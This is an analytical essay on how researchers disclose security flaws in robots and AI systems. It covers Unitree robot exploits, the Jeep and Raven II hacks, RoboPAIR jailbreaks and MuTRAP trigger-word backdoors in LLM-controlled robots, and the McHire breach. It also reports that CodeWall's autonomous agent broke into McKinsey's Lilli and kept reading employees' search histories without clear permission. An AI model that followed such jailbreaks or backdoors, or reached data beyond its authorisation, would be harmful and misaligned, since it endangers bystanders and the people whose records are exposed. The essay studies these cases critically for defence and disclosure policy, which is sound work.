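Makris and Finisterre had several reasons for publishing. Makris had earlier found a hidden way into the Go1, and another security group, DarkNavy, said it had reported a flaw to Unitree in 2022 and got no response. People with dangerous jobs were also using Unitree's robots. Nottinghamshire Police in England was testing a Go2, and they list armed sieges and building searches among its intended uses. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the force before publishing, and that it ignored him. He was right to try, because a police force can take a robot out of service without anyone publishing the flaw.

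In *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), AHA!, a hackers' group that can issue CVE numbers, imagines a robot sent into a hostage situation. The hostage-taker takes control of the robot and walks it back towards the others, which also fall under his control as they come into range.

Unitree announced on 29 September, nine days after publication, that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not repair the flaw. Publication quickly led Unitree to promise a fix, but for at least 17 days anyone could download a working attack on robots whose owners had no patch. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias, told IEEE Spectrum that owners could switch off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which most owners cannot do.

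The CVE numbers came out on 26 September, six days after the attack program. A university that relies on the CVE catalogue to learn of flaws in its equipment therefore found out about these later than anyone who followed the researchers online. The researchers had spent four months preparing to publish and could have arranged the numbers first.

### The same company answers

Laflamme's dealings with Unitree began a month after UniPwn. He and another researcher, Ruikai, split the cost of a Go2 and found a way to run their own code on it within two days. On 29 October 2025 they wrote to the security address that Unitree had set up during its exchange with Finisterre. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives the dates of what followed. Unitree replied the next day, received the technical details and a video, and asked the pair to try the attack on newer software. The attack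 failed there, but they found another one that same day. Unitree's engineers reproduced both attacks in November and opened an official reporting site on the 19th. The researchers sent a 60-day disclosure notice on 30 December, Unitree released patches on 24 February 2026, and the pair published a few days later.

About a week after the pair sent their first report, a researcher at a Chinese security lab shared it on X. The pair had given Unitree a private link, so someone must have passed it on. Laflamme believes the person who posted it made an honest mistake, and the post came down after he complained. But it had already made the details of an unpatched flaw public, which coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent.

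Laflamme also thinks that Unitree was trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn. This is some evidence that publication worked, even though it did not produce a prompt patch. Publication deserves only part of the credit, because by July, while Finisterre was still complaining in private, Unitree had already created the security address, advertised for security staff and promised the reporting site.

In May 2026 Laflamme found another way into the G1. By then each robot had its own key instead of a shared one, but Unitree's server would give a robot's key to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. With this key and a second flaw in the robot's software, an attacker could take over the computer that controls the robot's motors, cameras and speakers.

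According to Laflamme's timeline, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Unitree added the missing ownership check between 1 July and 6 August. It paid him $5,000 on 6 August, $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for a separate flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his bounties at $6,700, without a breakdown. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

Laflamme published on 27 August. The server check had already blocked his exact attack, so an intruder now needed an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. The Hacker News could not find a confirmed fixed version of the robots' own software when it published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) the next day. The Russian security magazine Xakep reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws but had not said whether customers could install them. According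 to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme later said that Unitree had released new firmware, the software inside the robot, on 1 September, but he had not checked that it worked. If he knew the release was only days away, he had little reason to publish before it.

He also showed that one infected G1 could attack another, using two robots in one room. This proves that infection can spread but doesn't show how far it would travel through a warehouse or a campus. Larger tests would be hard to justify because Bluetooth passes through walls, and a self-spreading program could infect a robot next door whose owner never agreed to the experiment.

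Makris had meanwhile stopped writing to Unitree. In February 2026, within days of Laflamme's Go2 article, he disclosed that outsiders could alter the company's firmware updates and make a robot accept them as genuine. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that nobody tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". Unitree's reporting site had been running for three months by then. Makris had first contacted AHA! on 30 December, so he could have given Unitree eight weeks' notice without delaying publication.

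The danger was smaller this time, because AHA! knew of no public method for installing an altered update without the owner's knowledge. Hobbyists could also use the accompanying software to study their own robots. But a bad experience with a vendor justifies giving it a short deadline, and Makris gave Unitree no time at all. If an attacker had found a use for the flaw before Unitree could respond, customers would have suffered for the company's poor conduct.

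### Publish, wait or keep quiet

People who favour full disclosure argue that owners can switch off a dangerous robot immediately, but only if they know about the danger. A vendor that keeps a report secret can decide for them that they will keep using it. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) argues more narrowly that when private reporting fails, publication can warn people and point them to workarounds. Published attacks also help other researchers. Laflamme and Ruikai used UniPwn to get into their own Go2 before they found its other flaws.

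Much of this argument supports publishing a warning but not a working attack. Owners need to know which models are affected, what an intruder could do with them and how to reduce the risk. They can switch off a robot without knowing how to break into it. A vendor may dismiss a warning that comes without proof, but a researcher can show the attack to a coordinator or a reporter, as Azdoufal did with his vacuum. The UniPwn researchers had good reason to publish something in September, but much less reason to include a program that anyone could run.

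Coordinated disclosure can allow owners to get a repair before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. With UniBLEed, Unitree closed the server route three weeks before Laflamme explained it. In the meantime, however, the researcher and the vendor know about a danger that the owners don't. They could tell owners early to switch off Bluetooth without saying why, but a skilled attacker could then guess where to look. Whether the secrecy is fair to owners depends on whether the vendor is using the time to repair anything, so a deadline should depend on progress. Unitree's engineers reproduced Laflamme's Go2 attacks within three weeks, but they gave Finisterre no sign that they had begun work.

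Keeping quiet about a flaw can also have merit. Suppose a vendor has gone out of business and thousands of its robots have a flaw that nobody will ever patch. Publishing the details gives attackers a permanent way to exploit the robots, and owners must either live with the risk or throw the robot away. If nobody else has found the flaw, keeping quiet might prevent both harms.

A researcher can't know that he is the only one who has found a flaw. DJI credited two other people with finding the problem that Azdoufal reported, and Laflamme's private report was on X within about a week. If the researcher stays silent, new customers also keep buying the robot. A police force choosing a robot for armed sieges needs to know that a stranger could take control of it, even if the researcher never explains how. In the case of the abandoned robots, I am inclined to say that the researcher has to make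 the warning public but can keep the details secret for good.

### How often vendors repair

Makris and Finisterre gave up on Unitree because they did not expect it to repair anything. Other robot vendors' behavior suggests that this expectation was reasonable. In 2017, two researchers at the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots, including machines from SoftBank and Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 flaws. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), written by one of the two, four of six vendors replied to their reports. Two promised repairs but never made them, and one flaw got a patch more than a year later.

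The same researcher contributed to Alias's 2026 tests of the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner. The team contacted all three vendors, and Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". This reply spares researchers a 90-day wait, but it doesn't protect people who wear the exoskeleton, and Hypershell will probably learn about its next serious flaw only when it becomes public.

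IOActive concludes that relations between the industry and security researchers have not materially improved since 2017. Six vendors in one study and three in another are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and IOActive sells security assessments to robot companies. The review also omits Unitree, which had patched a Go2 flaw two months earlier and was responding to emails.

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, has made a broader count. On 2 December 2026 it launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, with help from the security firm VicOne. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot flaws (49.8 per cent), compared with 90 per cent of AI software flaws, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

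Some of the other 128 robot flaws may have been fixed. Some vendors fix flaws without announcing it, and often nobody outside the company checks. Laflamme had not tested the September firmware for the G1, so a careful cataloguer might have listed UniBLEed as unconfirmed even if the patch worked. Much AI software is open to public inspection, which makes its fixes easier to confirm. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not all 40 percentage points.

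An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws over a network, without a login or any action by the owner. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has demonstrated the attacks.

### Why a robot takes longer to patch

Unitree could add its ownership check on a server, so every G1 owner benefited without installing anything. The flaws in the robot itself needed new firmware, which a vendor has to write for each affected model and owners then have to install. UniPwn affected four product lines, two four-legged and two humanoid. A patch that disrupts timing may delay a chatbot's answer by a second, but it may make a 90-pound walking robot fall on someone. The vendor therefore has to test on real machines, and Unitree's timeline of quarters or years may have been reasonable.

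An owner who follows the advice to isolate a robot from the internet may also cut it off from updates. The update method can itself be a weakness, as Makris's February disclosure showed, because a robot that can't distinguish the vendor's firmware from an attacker's may install either.

Some customers also want the access that a patch would remove. Laflamme expects one of his two Go2 flaws to stay open in the EDU version, which Unitree sells for education and research, because people buy that version to run their own programs on it. Unitree could still require a login before the robot accepts a program, but any repair has to let the owner run programs, which is also what an attacker would like to do.

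Vendors with small security teams also have to choose what to repair first, and the usual severity scores are a poor guide for robots. AHA! estimated the severity of UniPwn's main flaw at 7.3 out of 10. The scoring system it used measures damage to data and computer systems, regardless of whether the computer can move. In 2018, IOActive helped develop an alternative that includes safety and the robot's surroundings. A flaw that stops a robot may deserve lower priority in an empty laboratory than in a hospital corridor.

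### Deadlines when AI finds the flaws

A 90-day deadline carries the risk that someone else will find or use the flaw before the 90 days are up. For robots, that risk was once fairly low, because few people understood both security and robotics. IOActive argues that AI has removed this protection, since an AI agent can supply much of the expertise that an attacker lacks. Alias's tests of consumer robots were one example, and other AI systems are finding flaws in ordinary software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic tested its Claude models on code with 21 known historical bugs, and that the models found 11 without hints.

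If the chance that someone else discovers a flaw is 2 per cent a month, it is about 6 per cent over a three-month deadline. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the three-month chance rises to about 49 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates for robots, but if the real rates are rising, the case for shorter deadlines gets stronger.

Shorter deadlines won't make a humanoid easier to test, however. AI may help engineers write a patch, but someone still has to test it by watching the robot walk. The same tools can also produce more reports than a small team can handle. Laflamme described Unitree's security staff as badly overstretched when they were dealing with two flaws he had reported.

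Keeping track of flaws also becomes more important as their number grows. Alias can issue CVE numbers itself, but GCVE's public catalogue entry *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) shows no new records from Alias over one 180-day period. Alias keeps its own database of robot flaws, which is useful to people who know about it, but a hospital that checks its equipment against the CVE catalogue would miss any flaw listed only in Alias's database.

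It would make sense for researchers to set separate deadlines for server and firmware fixes. A vendor can often correct a server in days, so a researcher could allow a few weeks for that and longer for the firmware, provided the vendor reports progress and tells owners about any precaution they can take. Laflamme's disclosure roughly followed this order, although he published the details just before the firmware came out. A vendor that refuses all reports, as Hypershell did, should not get the longer deadline, because it would not use the time. The researcher should warn its customers promptly and keep the working attack private.

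## Cars, surgical robots and jailbroken robots: tests that move a machine

Makris and Finisterre rebooted a Unitree robot to show that they controlled it. Rebooting does little harm if the robot is sitting down. It is harder to show harmlessly that an attacker could make a machine crash or cut someone. Researchers have tested such claims on a public highway, on a surgical robot and on robots that take instructions from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The highway test endangered passing drivers, while the later tests endangered almost nobody.

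### A Jeep on the highway

In 2015 the journalist Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee onto a highway in St. Louis at 70 miles an hour. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek sat with a laptop in Miller's house about ten miles away. They had found a way into the Jeep's entertainment system through its cellular connection, and from there into the systems that control the car. They turned on the cold air, changed the radio station and ran the wipers, and then they disabled the transmission.

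The Jeep slowed to a crawl on a long overpass with no hard shoulder. Drivers behind Greenberg honked and went round him, and he saw a lorry approaching in his mirror. He begged the researchers to stop. He eventually rolled down an exit ramp, restarted the car and found an empty lot, where the researchers continued the experiment. They disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

Unlike the lorry driver, Greenberg had agreed to take part. But he wrote in Wired that the researchers had refused to tell him which attacks they planned, so that the experience would be realistic.

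Miller and Valasek had taken more care in disclosing the flaw to Chrysler than in protecting other drivers during the test. They had been sharing their findings with the company for nearly nine months, and it posted a software update on 16 July, five days before Greenberg's article appeared. But owners had to install the update from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer, and few people check a carmaker's website for updates. Three days after the article, Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. By then, measures on the mobile network had also blocked the researchers' route into the cars.

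Critics, including other security professionals, objected that the drivers around Greenberg had not consented. On safety, the researchers answered that they had assured him beforehand they would do nothing life-threatening. They defended the publicity by saying that drivers should know about the problem and complain to carmakers. They also had reason to expect carmakers to be dismissive. In 2013 they had taken control of a Ford and a Toyota using a laptop plugged into the dashboard, and the manufacturers had played this down because the attack required someone inside the car.

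This history justifies a remote demonstration, but not one in traffic. The researchers controlled the Jeep remotely in the empty lot too, and a video of it sliding into a ditch would have alarmed Chrysler's customers. They chose to cause the highway breakdown from a house where neither of them could see the overpass or the lorry, so it can't be excused as one more of the accidental breakdowns that happen on highways every day.

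### Rubber blocks instead of a patient

A surgeon can operate through a robot many miles away, and an attacker can target the connection between them. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, tested what such an attacker could do. At the University of Washington, they put a computer between an operator's console and the Raven II, a research robot with two arms that hold surgical tools.

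Twenty engineering and computer science students, aged 19 to 28, took part in the study, which the university's ethics board had approved. They did a simplified version of a standard exercise for trainee surgeons, using the robot's graspers to move three rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other. The students knew that attacks might come, but not when or of what kind. Greenberg drove under similar conditions, but a surprised student risked only dropping a block.

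When the attacking computer randomly discarded some of the operator's commands, the robot's arms jerked, and with nine out of ten commands missing the robot was almost unusable. When it swapped the controls for the left and right arms, the students adjusted within about a second and a half. Random combinations of altered commands were harder to handle and led students to drop blocks or move the arms outside the permitted area. In the most serious attack, the intruder controlled the robot and the operator's commands had no effect.

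Delays of a fraction of a second also had a large effect. The paper gives times for three students, who needed between 33 and 65 seconds without interference. One student's time rose from 33 seconds to 745 when the delay varied between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. Bonaci and colleagues put the average slowdown at about five times. The mean of the printed times rises nearly sevenfold, from 46 seconds to 310, but three people are too few for either figure to be precise.

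The team also exploited the robot's emergency stop. The Raven halts if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. An attacker could send one such command to interrupt an operation, or keep sending them to prevent anyone from restarting the robot.

Watching a student move blocks doesn't show how a surgeon would cope with a bleeding patient and a robot arm that lags. The researchers cited earlier work in which surgeons and non-surgeons did about equally well on simple tasks like this one after practice, but surgery isn't simple. The study therefore can't predict how often an attack would injure someone. It didn't need to, because no hospital would knowingly use a robot that strangers could control.

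### Talking a robot into it

An intruder had to understand the Raven's control messages to attack it. A robot run by a language model accepts ordinary sentences, so an attacker may be able to misuse it by talking to it. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center, describes a YouTuber who used a voice command to make a robot dog with a flamethrower shoot flames at him.

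In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. A third model scores how far the answer complies with the harmful request, and a fourth checks whether the robot could carry it out. The first model uses the scores to revise the request, for up to ten rounds.

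The team tried this on three systems, with a different level of access to each. The first was Dolphins, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, whose inner workings are public. It only wrote driving plans in response to short video clips, so no car moved. The second was a Jackal, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath Robotics, which the team ran with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team knew the model's instructions and the robot's design. The model could not override the robot's lower-level controls. The third was a Unitree Go2 robot dog, which the team could reach only by voice. They borrowed it from a colleague's laboratory with his permission.

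For each system they chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each one five times.

| System | Direct request | Asked again with less detail | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal wheeled robot | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 robot dog | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The middle column matters more than RoboPAIR's perfect score, which attracted attention. After a robot refused to deliver a bomb, the testers told it to walk forward a metre and sit down, and it usually did. Whether this counts as a jailbreak is debatable, because there was no bomb, and walking and sitting on request are normal functions of a robot dog. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that walking forward is harmful only if someone is in the way. Their success rates therefore measure how readily the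 systems complied, and are of little use for estimating how many people an attacker could hurt.

More worryingly, the testers could use voice commands to make the Go2 switch off its obstacle avoidance. It would then walk into anything in its path.

These success rates come from models that date from 2022 to 2024 and have since been replaced, but the general problem has outlasted them. In November 2025, Lindahl, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reported tests in which AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compared this to breaking their leg. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced an automated attack that uses harmless-sounding instructions to lead a robot to do something dangerous, so a filter that looks for harmful words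 would have little to catch.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey from January 2026, describes methods like RoboPAIR as requiring heavy computation and significant access to the target model. This is fair for Dolphins, but less so for the Go2, which the testers reached by voice after at most ten rounds of searching. Attackers can also ask again with less detail, which takes almost no effort.

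### A toy knife and a model hand

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Binghamton University in New York, tested what could happen if someone tampered with a robot's model before the robot's owner used it, instead of jailbreaking it afterwards. The test was based on a common arrangement in which many robots share one large model on a server, and each kind of robot adds a small set of learned settings for its own work, such as cooking.

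In this scenario, the attacker trains those settings or supplies the examples used to train them. He leaves most examples alone, but adds a nonsense word to some requests and pairs them with a harmful plan. This creates a backdoor, a hidden way to make a system misbehave, and the robot works normally until someone uses the word.

The team tested the attack on seven openly available models. With the trigger word, the models produced between 97 and 100 per cent of the harmful steps the attacker wanted. Without it, they almost never produced harmful steps, so an owner who tested the robot on everyday requests would probably notice nothing. The tests covered only household tasks and did not include proprietary models.

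The figures come from written plans, so the researchers also ran one on a real robot, an industrial arm on a wheeled Segway base. They laid out toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand, and asked the robot to serve an apple, adding the trigger word. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and moved it toward the hand.

The toy knife was a sensible precaution even for runs in which nobody intended to use the trigger, because other words could also set off the harmful plan, and a real knife could have injured someone nearby. In a version with ten trigger words, other words in the same position set off the plan 2.5 per cent of the time. When the team chose the triggers by simpler methods, the rate rose to 71.6 per cent.

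Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) presented both an attack and a defence at IROS, a robotics conference. The defence, *PROTEA*, uses a second language model to judge the robot's plan. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks one action at a time and keeps a record of what has changed. The record matters when no single step looks dangerous. For example, a robot may put medicine in a box and later throw the box away. The second step looks like tidying unless the record shows that the medicine is inside.

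The researchers tested PROTEA by inserting harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans, sometimes scattering the harmful steps among harmless ones. When six language models read each plan in full without PROTEA, the best caught about 95 per cent of the harmful plans and the weakest about half. PROTEA helped the weaker models considerably, but it mostly caused false alarms with GPT and Grok models, which flagged actions such as walking towards a bin. The share of Grok-3-mini's alarms that were false rose from 7 to 31 per cent.

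Shiqi Zhang, a professor on the team, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. That is fair, but a judge that misses one harmful plan in 20 should not be the only safeguard when a robot holds a knife near a person. Frequent false alarms also give owners a reason to turn it off. The harmful plans in the tests fall into six categories, including fire, poisoning and harm to animals, but none covers cutting a person, where the publicity would lead readers to expect the strongest evidence.

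### Safeguards that the attacker cannot reach

Engineers have long had ways to prevent moving machines from hurting people. Security tests need these safeguards even more than ordinary tests do, because the tester is trying to make the machine misbehave.

Everyone on a closed track or inside a fenced area of a laboratory has agreed to be there. The test area has to extend farther than the machine could travel before someone stops it. Greenberg's Jeep ended up in a ditch even though it was driven in an empty lot.

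Lower speed greatly reduces the remaining risk, because a moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed. A car at 70 miles an hour has 49 times as much energy as the same car at 10. If an attack works only at high speed, a tester can put the car on rollers so that the wheels turn while it stays in place. Limits on force also reduce the risk from a robot arm. When altered commands required too much from the Raven's motors, a safety mechanism cut the current and the arms slowed down.

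Dummy targets protect people when other precautions fail. Researchers can use a toy knife to show that a robot will follow a plan to cut someone, and a real knife would only add danger. But a heavy arm can injure a person even when its gripper is empty, so researchers still have to keep their distance.

An emergency stop needs to work even if an attacker controls the software. The safest arrangement is a button that cuts power to the motors directly, held by someone whose only job is to watch the machine. The Raven's automatic stop depended on the same command stream that the attacker had infiltrated, and anyone who could talk to the Go2 could turn off its obstacle avoidance. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, found a newer version of the Raven's problem. An attacker can cause a robot's language model to halt by slipping short phrases that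 sound like safety warnings into what the robot hears. A vendor that makes a robot quick to stop for safety may therefore also make it easy to sabotage.

Stopping isn't always safe either. The Jeep was most dangerous when it had nearly stopped, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal reports that Neura Robotics, a German company, designs its robots to fold up if their joints fail, so they sink to the floor instead of toppling. The Raven has brakes on three joints of each arm that hold the tool still if the power fails. A tester should find out what a machine does when it loses power before relying on a power cut to stop it.

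Researchers can also do much of the work before any machine moves. Robey's team searched for jailbreaks on a computer, using a copy of the Go2's instructions, and read the robot only the finished requests. The Binghamton team used a simulation to put a cat on a stove. After that, a physical run only has to show that the robot can carry out the plan, and one run with toys is enough for that.

### Publishing an attack on a machine

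Someone who copies a published physical attack may injure people, so it matters how many vulnerable machines are already in use. More than a million Jeeps and other Chrysler vehicles were vulnerable when Miller and Valasek planned to present their work at a security conference in August 2015, after Chrysler had a fix. They told Wired that they would leave out the part of the attack that rewrote the software on one of the car's chips, which a copycat would need months to reproduce. Chrysler still objected to the release of instructions. But the recall had begun by the time of the conference, and the omission partly protected owners who were slow to install the update.

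Bonaci and colleagues published a defence together with the attack. They found that encrypting the messages put no noticeable extra load on the processor and used about three megabytes of memory. Encryption combined with a check on who sent each message would prevent an intruder from adding commands, but not from delaying or discarding the surgeon's. They proposed addressing those attacks by monitoring the connection for signs of interference. Publication also exposed few people to danger because the Raven was a research platform at 12 universities.

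Robey's team sent a draft to NVIDIA, Clearpath, Unitree and leading AI companies before publishing, and thanked the three robot companies for a thoughtful dialogue. The team then released full examples of jailbreaks without a tested defence. They argued that robots were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that an attacker would need physical access to the Jackal or the Go2. They also pointed out that published attacks on chatbots had led to better defences.

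The argument about access failed within a year, when UniPwn gave anyone in Bluetooth range a way to take over a Go2 without talking to it. The argument about defences held up better, since several of the same researchers proposed RoboGuard in 2025. Altaweel and colleagues describe it as a system that applies general safety rules to a robot's surroundings and removes unsafe steps from its plans.

Withholding the team's most polished examples until RoboGuard was ready would have protected few people, since asking again with less detail worked almost as well. A fixed deadline like those researchers set for firmware would not have helped much either, because no single patch can enable a robot to detect when walking forward is dangerous. Owners could act on the warning immediately by keeping voice-controlled robots away from people who might get hurt.

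The Binghamton attack was public for about nine months before its defence. An early version of the attack appeared in April 2025 and the defence, PROTEA, in January 2026, although news reports in October 2026 presented them together. Al Nahian and colleagues left defences to later work and do not mention notifying any company. They explain the method and give the training settings in their paper, and the project's web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, has recordings of harmful and harmless runs.

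This was less risky than it sounds, because the researchers had put the backdoor into their own copies of the models, and no customer owned a robot that would respond to their trigger words. An attacker would first have to get tampered settings into someone else's product. Companies that buy such settings from outside suppliers need the paper most. They can use the published method to build a backdoored copy and test whether their checks detect it. They could also run PROTEA on the plans this copy produces. The defence paper did not include that test and used plans that the researchers had altered by other means.

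## Company chatbots entered without an invitation

The Binghamton researchers tampered only with their own copies of AI models. Someone who tests a company's live chatbot may also reach the records behind it. In 2025 two researchers got into the system that handles McDonald's job applications. In 2026 an AI agent got into the assistant that McKinsey consultants use. The testers owned neither system, and the records were about job seekers and employees who didn't know about the tests.

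### The password was 123456

About 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia. The vendor, Paradox.ai, built Olivia to collect applicants' contact details, ask which shifts they can work and give them a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry became curious after reading complaints on Reddit about the bot's nonsensical answers. They explain in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they spent a few hours on the site and began by applying for a job.

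They tried to trick Olivia with hidden instructions, but the bot's replies seemed to come from a preset list. Then they noticed a login link for Paradox.ai staff. They entered 123456 as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai.

So far Carroll and Curry had found a terrible password but no evidence that it exposed anyone. They applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and saw that their application's number was a little over 64 million. When they tried a lower number, they got the details of a real applicant. The "IDOR" in their title is the name for this kind of flaw, in which a system returns a record without checking whether the person asking may see it. Each record could include a name, email address, phone number, home address and a digital key for logging in as that applicant. They write that this login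 would "presumably" reveal more, which suggests they didn't try it.

The researchers say they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. That figure probably comes from the record numbers, and the actual number of people may be much lower. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says most of the chat records were not linked to a candidate and held no personal information, though it gives no total of its own. According to the company, the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained applicants' personal details. Seven is a small sample from a system of that size, but they might not have needed any. They had already applied to their local McDonald's and could have looked for that application instead, if they had some way to work out its number.

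Reporting the flaw was harder than finding it. Paradox.ai's security page told visitors they didn't have to worry about security, and the company listed no contact for security reports, so Carroll and Curry emailed people at random. They reached Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June 2025. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later, and by 7:31 p.m. the password no longer worked. Paradox.ai says it fixed everything within a few hours. The researchers got confirmation the following evening, after asking again.

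The best argument for what Carroll and Curry did is that the company's own penetration testers, who had permission, had missed the problem even though the account had been unused since 2019.

Paradox.ai said the flaw had affected only one client, but its publication led Krebs on Security (2025) to examine passwords that malware had stolen in June from a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam. The developer had at one time used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company had passed two security audits in 2019, but said it did not hold contractors to the same standards as its own staff at the time.

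McDonald's said it was disappointed in Paradox.ai. A security adviser quoted in *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, in Communications of the ACM, was less willing to blame only the vendor. He said default passwords often stay in place because the vendor and its client each assume the other will change them.

### Two hours inside Lilli

McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, answers consultants' questions using the firm's past research. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by CodeWall, a start-up that sells security tests by such agents, looked for a way into Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no password and no human supervising it. It found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's functions, 22 of which required no login. One of these 22 was open to SQL injection, among the oldest types of flaw on the web, which let the agent run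 its own commands on the live service's database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in AI usage.

McKinsey confirmed part of this.

| | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's statement to The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Anyone could read and write to the whole database | Confirms a vulnerability, fixed within hours |
| What was reachable | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts | Gives no figures |
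| What the agent read | Some live data, including employees' search histories | No evidence that anyone unauthorised accessed client data or confidential client information |
| What the agent changed | Claims no changes to Lilli's instructions | Does not address this |

The large numbers may be counts of what the database held, since a query can count messages without displaying any of them. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but complains that CodeWall blurs what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied out. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence that would settle this. Some readers missed the distinction. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) states that the agent "accessed" all 46.5 million messages, while CodeWall's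 own caption calls the data "accessible".

However, CodeWall says that after the first real employee's identifier appeared, the agent did combine two flaws to read individual employees' search histories. McKinsey's statement covers only client information, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. But a consultant's searches may reveal which company a client hopes to buy, and it is unclear whether McKinsey would count such searches as client information.

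### Whether a disclosure policy is an invitation

Price told The Stack that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which in his view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". Digital Health Insights later added that the hack was part of McKinsey's programme on HackerOne, a company that hosts disclosure programmes, and that the programme invites people to probe "designated" systems. Kiledjian had found no confirmation that Lilli was one of those systems, and the Digital Health Insights update doesn't provide any.

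A disclosure policy may only explain where to send a report, or it may also give permission to test. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* leave each company to set its own scope and conditions, so testers have to read each company's policy. Many give only narrow permission. MCC, a US foreign aid agency, allows testing only on the websites it lists. BCG, a rival of McKinsey, forbids access to any third party's data in its *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* and withholds safe harbour, the promise of legal protection, from anyone who ignores this. Contextual AI's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* treats good-faith research as authorised but gives no permission to access data that the tester doesn't own. The publisher McGraw Hill tells testers in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* to stop and report immediately if they find anything that identifies a person.

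McGraw Hill's rule would have required CodeWall's agent to stop at the first employee's identifier. The agent wrote "WOW!" in its reasoning at that point and continued until it had established that there were tens of millions of messages. McKinsey's rules may permit more. But a tester who relies on them should be able to point to the sentence that covers Lilli, and CodeWall's post cites only the existence of a policy.

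McKinsey's reaction gives Price some support. By his account, the company's staff were professional, corrected his draft and agreed on the publication date. This suggests that McKinsey did not regard CodeWall as an enemy, but it doesn't show that McKinsey had authorised the test, because a company has good reasons to cooperate with anyone who has just shown that they can read its database. A tester without clear authorisation has weak protection. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* calls disclosure "inherently murky", and HackerOne promises more help to testers who follow the guidelines more closely. US prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith researchers, but that policy doesn't replace the owner's permission.

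CodeWall says the agent itself suggested McKinsey, partly because the firm had a disclosure policy. But Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations that publish such policies and meet a few other conditions, so he had chosen the kind of target before the model named one. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms involving AI, lists AI as the main cause and the intent as deliberate, but Price set the conditions and let the agent run.

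An agent could probably read a list of permitted systems as accurately as a person, and perhaps more patiently. When the list is unclear, a human tester can write to the company and wait for an answer, and a developer could require an agent to do the same. CodeWall's account gives no sign that its agent asked anyone. The agent's method of picking targets could also discourage companies from publishing policies at all. If having a policy makes a company a target for an uninvited break-in, a cautious lawyer may recommend taking the policy down, and researchers like Carroll and Curry would again have to email people at random. HackerOne offers to help researchers contact large organisations that have no policy, but a direct address is faster.

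### Changing what the assistant tells people

Lilli's database also held its system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before a user's question. They cover how Lilli should answer, which sources it should cite and what it should refuse. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command.

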